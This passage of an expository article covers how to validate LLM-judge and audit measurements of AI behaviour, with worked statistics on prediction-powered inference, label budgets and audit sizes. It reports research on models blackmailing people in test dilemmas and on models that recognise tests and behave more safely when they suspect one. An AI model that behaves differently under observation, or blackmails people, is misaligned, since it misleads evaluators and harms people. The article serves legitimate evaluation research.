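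The same pattern seems to appear in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments with Sonnet 4 are better evidence. The audits are themselves automated and may miss problems that neither measurement covers.

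It is hard to predict which training will carry over. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result for a similar method. Training on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs had opposite effects on tests close to the documents, but the difference disappeared in ordinary chats and in tasks where the model acted as an agent. Developers therefore have to measure the effect on tests that were not used in training, and continue to keep some of those tests out of training.

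### Models that recognise a test

People who know that someone is watching may behave better, and so may language models. This is a problem of transport that better labels cannot solve. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the conversations it treats as real and 0.5% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, then

rate in tests = 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

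rate in real use = 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%

Expert raters who read every test conversation would correctly find misbehaviour in 1.4% of them, and the mean residual in the test would be zero. The error would appear only in outputs from real use.

Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test transcript received a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was that company's best at telling them apart. The problem may therefore grow as models become more capable.

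Measurements of this ability can also fail to carry over from one setting to another. Earlier researchers chose their questions for GPT-4.1 and used them on every model, which Li and colleagues found could understate another model's ability by up to 8 percentage points. The source of the real transcripts also mattered. All the models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, so a different mix of transcripts could change which model scored highest.

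A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or behave differently when it does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that test awareness in 37 open models consisted of at least three weakly related traits. The evidence that such awareness changes behaviour is mixed. According to Bharadwaj's summary, Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models more often mention being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety. When Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress such awareness, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). But in another experiment, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding remarks about being tested to open models' reasoning, or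 removing them, had at most a small effect on their answers.

These findings are compatible if such remarks reflect a model's awareness of being tested but do not themselves change its behaviour. Deleting a remark may leave in place whatever led the model to write it. The same paper cites evidence that what models learn about tests in training may make them behave more safely, even when they never mention it. The absence of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model has not noticed it is being tested.

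However, a high rate of suspicion does not always invalidate a test. In the example, if the model also suspected a test in 80% of real conversations, it would misbehave in 1.4% of both test and real conversations. The problem is a difference in suspicion between the two settings, so developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested in each. The *Beam Model Technical Report* makes this comparison and finds similar rates in safety evaluations and in deployment, except for tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that their simulated conversations raised about as much suspicion as real ones, and far less than traditional tests.

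The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested: the task itself and its surroundings, such as an unrealistic file system. Developers can reduce suspicion caused by the surroundings by making them more realistic. Suspicion caused by the task does no harm if the model will face the same task in real use, because it will be just as suspicious there. But many of the most serious risks involve tasks that nobody yet gives to AI systems. A model given one of these tasks has good reason to suspect a test, and there are no outputs from real use to show how it would otherwise behave.

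## How should a small budget of expensive measurements be spent?

A new model or a new group of users may require new reference measurements, and most teams can afford only a few hundred at a time. Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers often use their expert ratings to check an LLM judge, then discard them and report only the judge's scores. Including the ratings in the final estimate can correct the judge's bias.

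### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned an old idea from survey statistics into a general method for doing this. To estimate an average, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Score a large number of cases, N, with the proxy and average the scores.
2. Measure the reference on a random sample of n cases and calculate each residual, here the reference value minus the proxy score.
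3. Add the average residual to the average score.

At the chatbot company, the judge flags 6.5% of replies as sycophantic. On a typical labelled sample, the raters flag 4.5 percentage points fewer, so the corrected estimate is 2%.

This estimate is unbiased even if the proxy is poor, because any systematic error in the scores appears in the residuals with the opposite sign. But the labelled cases must come from the same population as the rest, which was not true of the scam reviews at Meta. The proxy must also be independent of the labelled cases. If the company had rewritten the judge's instructions to fix its mistakes on those 500 conversations, the residuals would be misleadingly small.

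The two averages come from separate cases, so their variances add up:

variance = Var(proxy)/N + Var(residual)/n

Suppose that half of a model's replies are good, which gives the outcome a variance of 0.25. A judge is wrong about 15% of them, equally often in each direction, so the residuals have a variance of 0.15. With 20,000 judge scores and 200 human labels, the variance of the estimate is

0.25/20,000 + 0.15/200 = 0.00076

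The 200 human labels alone would give a variance of 0.25/200 = 0.00125. The combined estimate is as precise as one from 328 human labels, and the margin of error shrinks from 6.9 percentage points to 5.4.

The same formula gives a much worse result for the sycophancy judge. Its many false alarms give the residuals a variance of 0.051, while the outcome itself has a variance of only 0.020. The 500 human labels would then be worth only about 190, so the company would do better to ignore the judge. Later versions of the method avoid this by multiplying the proxy scores by a weight λ:

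estimate = λ × average proxy score + average of (reference − λ × proxy score)

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and setting λ to 0 leaves only the human labels. The best value is

λ = Cov(reference, proxy) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(proxy)]

With this value, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone, though researchers have to estimate λ from their data. For the sycophancy judge, λ is 0.24, and the 500 labels give the precision of about 610. In the other example, λ is 0.69, and the 200 labels give the precision of 388 instead of 328. However, Darmon and colleagues prove that correction adds error if the proxy was already adequate.

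The company could instead correct the judge's results using its hit rate and false-alarm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops this correction and calculates its uncertainty. But *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance in large samples when the labels are a random sample of the target setting. If the labels are older and the rate of misbehaviour has since changed, the correction based on hit and false-alarm rates may still be better.

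### Why the saving is often less than half

With plenty of proxy scores and the best λ, the proxy reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between proxy and reference. That fraction is 0.49 in the first example and 0.18 for the sycophancy judge. Extra judge scores soon add little. In the first example, 200 labels with 20,000 judge scores are as informative as 388 labels alone, and an unlimited number of scores would raise that only to 392.

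Kim uses this relationship to plan studies. To match the precision of 200 human labels when the squared correlation is 0.7, a team needs 65 human labels if it also has 2,000 judge scores. It needs at least 60 no matter how many judge scores it collects. The squared correlation has to come from a pilot study, and a pilot that overestimates it leads to too small a sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for these calculations.

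Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of reference labels needed by at most half. Their theorem assumes that each output is either a success or a failure, that researchers choose the labelled cases at random, and that the judge agrees with the reference at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds. Under these assumptions, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels cannot exceed 0.5, and no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels by more than half.

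Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks. A judge that approves everything agrees with the reference 90% of the time but provides no information. A judge that misses half the failures and wrongly rejects the same number of good outputs also agrees 90% of the time, and its squared correlation with the reference is 0.20. The most informative judge at that level of agreement catches every failure but wrongly rejects one good output for each failure it catches, which gives a squared correlation of only 0.44.

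This limit especially matters for rare misbehaviour. The chatbot gives a sound reply 98% of the time, so a judge would have to agree with the raters on more than 98% of replies for the limit not to apply, and the sycophancy judge agrees on 94.7%.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings in labels on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With the leading models of 2024 as judges, the effective number of labels more than doubled only when the model under evaluation was the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The gain rose slightly above twofold for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for models about as strong as the judge. When the judge gives probabilities, the theorem covers only prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased method.

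The best way around the limit is to give the judge an easier task than the model's. For instance, checking whether an agent deleted a file is easier than completing the agent's whole task safely. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, each label can be worth up to eight labels used without the judge. Another way is to reuse one calibration for several models. Landesberg and Narayan cut costs fourteenfold this way, but it is valid only if the calibrated scores' errors average zero for each model.

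Adding more judges helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested how well a panel's votes matched the spread of opinions among many human raters on questions about what a text implies. The 32 judges matched that spread about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human labels per question, and by extrapolation an unlimited panel of similar judges would reach only 2.4 to 4.0. A panel may still be worth using because judges are so cheap, but it cannot reveal the errors its members share.

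*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows that several imperfect measurements can be used to correct one another without reference labels. The method assumes that their errors are independent once the true answer and observable features, such as a case's difficulty, are accounted for. This assumption is risky for LLM judges, given the nine judges' shared mistakes, and reference labels are the most direct way to check it.

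### Dividing the money between labels and scores

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best share of cases to label when a team chooses them at random:

share = √[(price of score / price of label) × mean squared residual / (outcome variance − mean squared residual)]

If a human label costs $1 and a judge score costs 1 cent, humans should label 12% of cases when using the judge that is wrong 15% of the time. The table compares three ways to spend about $400, without tuning λ.

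| Human labels | Judge scores | Precision, in human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 328 |
| 370 | 3,020 | 570 |

At these prices, the 20,000 judge scores in the first example cost as much as the 200 labels, and the company would have learned more by spending the whole budget on human labels. At a tenth of a cent each, the scores would cost only $20 and be well worth buying. If the mean squared residual is nearly as large as the outcome variance, the judge isn't worth using without calibration, and the team should label every case it can afford.

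### Comparing two versions

A comparison of two models needs its own calculation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that when both models answer the same prompts, the saving depends on the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. The judge in the earlier example, whose squared correlation with true quality was 0.9 across varied answers, would save 90% of the labels when the company estimates one version's average quality. But if the quality differences between two similar versions have a variance of 0.5, and the judge's errors add a variance of 2 to the score differences, the judge would save only 0.5 / 2.5, or 20%.

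When two versions of a system are compared, cases where both give the same output need no label, and sometimes that is most cases. Suppose a safety filter and its updated version disagree on 5% of cases, and a developer wants to know the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. This takes up to 0.05 / 0.0025² = 8,000 labels if the developer labels random cases, but at most 0.05² / 0.0025² = 400 if they label only cases where the filters disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proves that this approach is close to the best possible. Typical disagreement rates in its data ranged from below 0.1% to 15% for different kinds of update, so the saving is often large. The approach applies mainly to filters, classifiers and judges, since a chatbot rarely writes the same reply twice.

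### Which cases to label

A random sample is safest for a team that does not yet know what its proxy gets wrong, but it is inefficient for rare behaviour. Suppose the chatbot company instead labels 157 of the 6,500 flagged conversations and 343 of the 93,500 others, choosing at random within each group. The standard error of its estimate falls from 0.63 percentage points to 0.40, which would take about 1,240 labels with simple random sampling. This gain exceeds the twofold limit from Dorner and colleagues because that limit assumes random sampling from the whole population.

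The company has to know the selection probabilities to use this sample. About 8% of the 500 labelled replies will be sycophantic, four times the true rate, because flagged conversations were more likely to be selected. Weighting each labelled conversation by the number of conversations it represents, 41 for a flagged one and 273 for an unflagged one, brings the estimate back to 2%.

If raters had picked conversations that looked suspicious, nobody would know these numbers. Darmon and colleagues recommend weights from the sampling design over weights estimated afterwards. Estimated weights are correct only if the recorded features explain how people chose the cases.

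#### Uncertain cases

Labels are most informative where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues prove that the best probability of labelling a case is proportional to the square root of the proxy's expected squared error on that case, capped at 1. They used this rule to estimate how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's, with a stronger AI judge as the reference, and reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the usual budget.

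Much of that gain came from combining the two judges rather than from choosing the cases well. On that dataset and on another with human labels, the rule did only slightly better than random selection at the best fixed rate, because the weaker judge's stated uncertainty predicted its actual errors poorly. Kim's calculations also suggest modest gains. If the squared correlation is 0.8 for one group of cases and 0.1 for another, sampling the groups at different rates saves up to 12.9% of the labels. If the values are 0.6 and 0.3, it saves about 2%.

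A judge can also be confidently wrong, for example about a new kind of flattery, and this rule would then select few of the cases that reveal the problem. Asiaee proposes a safeguard for patching experiments that would also work here. Researchers draw half of their cases from the original population and aim the other half at suspected failures, so no case needs more than twice its normal weight. They can change the targets as results come in, as long as they set the sampling probabilities before seeing the next result.

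#### Extreme scores and costly mistakes

A team that acts on the highest-scoring cases needs labels for those cases. A random sample would miss a bias like the one in the best-of-100 example, where the winners' mean residual was about −1.8. But errors at the extremes are a poor guide to errors elsewhere, as Guided-AP showed when its correction was trained on only the largest estimates.

Some mistakes are also much more harmful than others. A team that wants to estimate total harm should make the probability of labelling a case proportional to its potential harm times the judge's typical error. Suppose failing to flag help with a weapon is 100 times as harmful as failing to flag flattery, and the judge makes that mistake a tenth as often. The typical error scales with the square root of the mistake rate, so it is √0.1, or about 0.32, times as large. The team should therefore label potential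 weapons cases about 32 times as often as potential flattery cases.

### How large an audit has to be

An audit asks whether the mean residual has moved away from zero in a new setting. For an 80% chance of detecting a given bias with a test at the usual 5% level, a team needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(residual) / bias²

If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the team wants to detect a bias of 0.05, it needs 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 280, labels. Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many. The overall average can hide a bias in one group of users, so a team may want to test each group separately. Detecting a bias of 0.05 in each of five groups takes about 280 labels per group, or 1,400 in total.

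One audit is not enough, because users change their habits, developers release new versions, and a judge rented from another developer may change too. But twelve monthly audits at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% among the twelve audits keeps that chance below 5% but raises the monthly sample from 280 to about 495. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results.

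Audits also have to include cases that the proxy accepted because, as Schultzberg showed for product updates, a decision rule stops producing evidence about the cases it lets through. Suppose the chatbot company's raters read only flagged conversations. A new style of flattery appears, and the judge's hit rate falls from 80% to 40%. The raters now find 800 sycophantic replies a month instead of 1,600, so the chatbot seems to have improved, although the true rate is still 2%. If they also read 700 random unflagged conversations, they would typically find nine sycophantic replies, up from three before the change.

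### What a validation report should state

The table lists what the chatbot company should report, using the sample of 157 flagged and 343 unflagged conversations.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and target setting | Monthly rate of sycophancy in all conversations with the current chatbot |
| Reference | Who the raters were, their instructions, how they handled unclear cases, and how often they agreed |
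| Proxy | The judge's version, prompt and threshold, and whether anyone adjusted it using the labelled cases |
| Selection of cases | Random within each group: 157 of 6,500 flagged, 343 of 93,500 unflagged |
| Errors | About 1,600 hits, 4,900 false alarms and 400 misses, the last estimated from only one or two labelled replies |
| Result | 2% after correction, with an interval of roughly 1% to 3% |
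| Differences between groups | Error rates by topic, tone and chatbot version, with the number of labels behind each |
| Past settings | Every setting where the team tested the judge, including those where it failed |
| Sensitivity of the next audit | 500 random labels would detect a shift of about 3 percentage points in the mean residual |
| Expiry | The date of the next audit, and the changes that would require an earlier one |

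A team that directed part of its sample at suspected failures should describe how it chose those cases and what share of the sample they made up. Where privacy allows, publishing each labelled case with its selection probability would let other researchers recalculate the result for a different mix of conversations.
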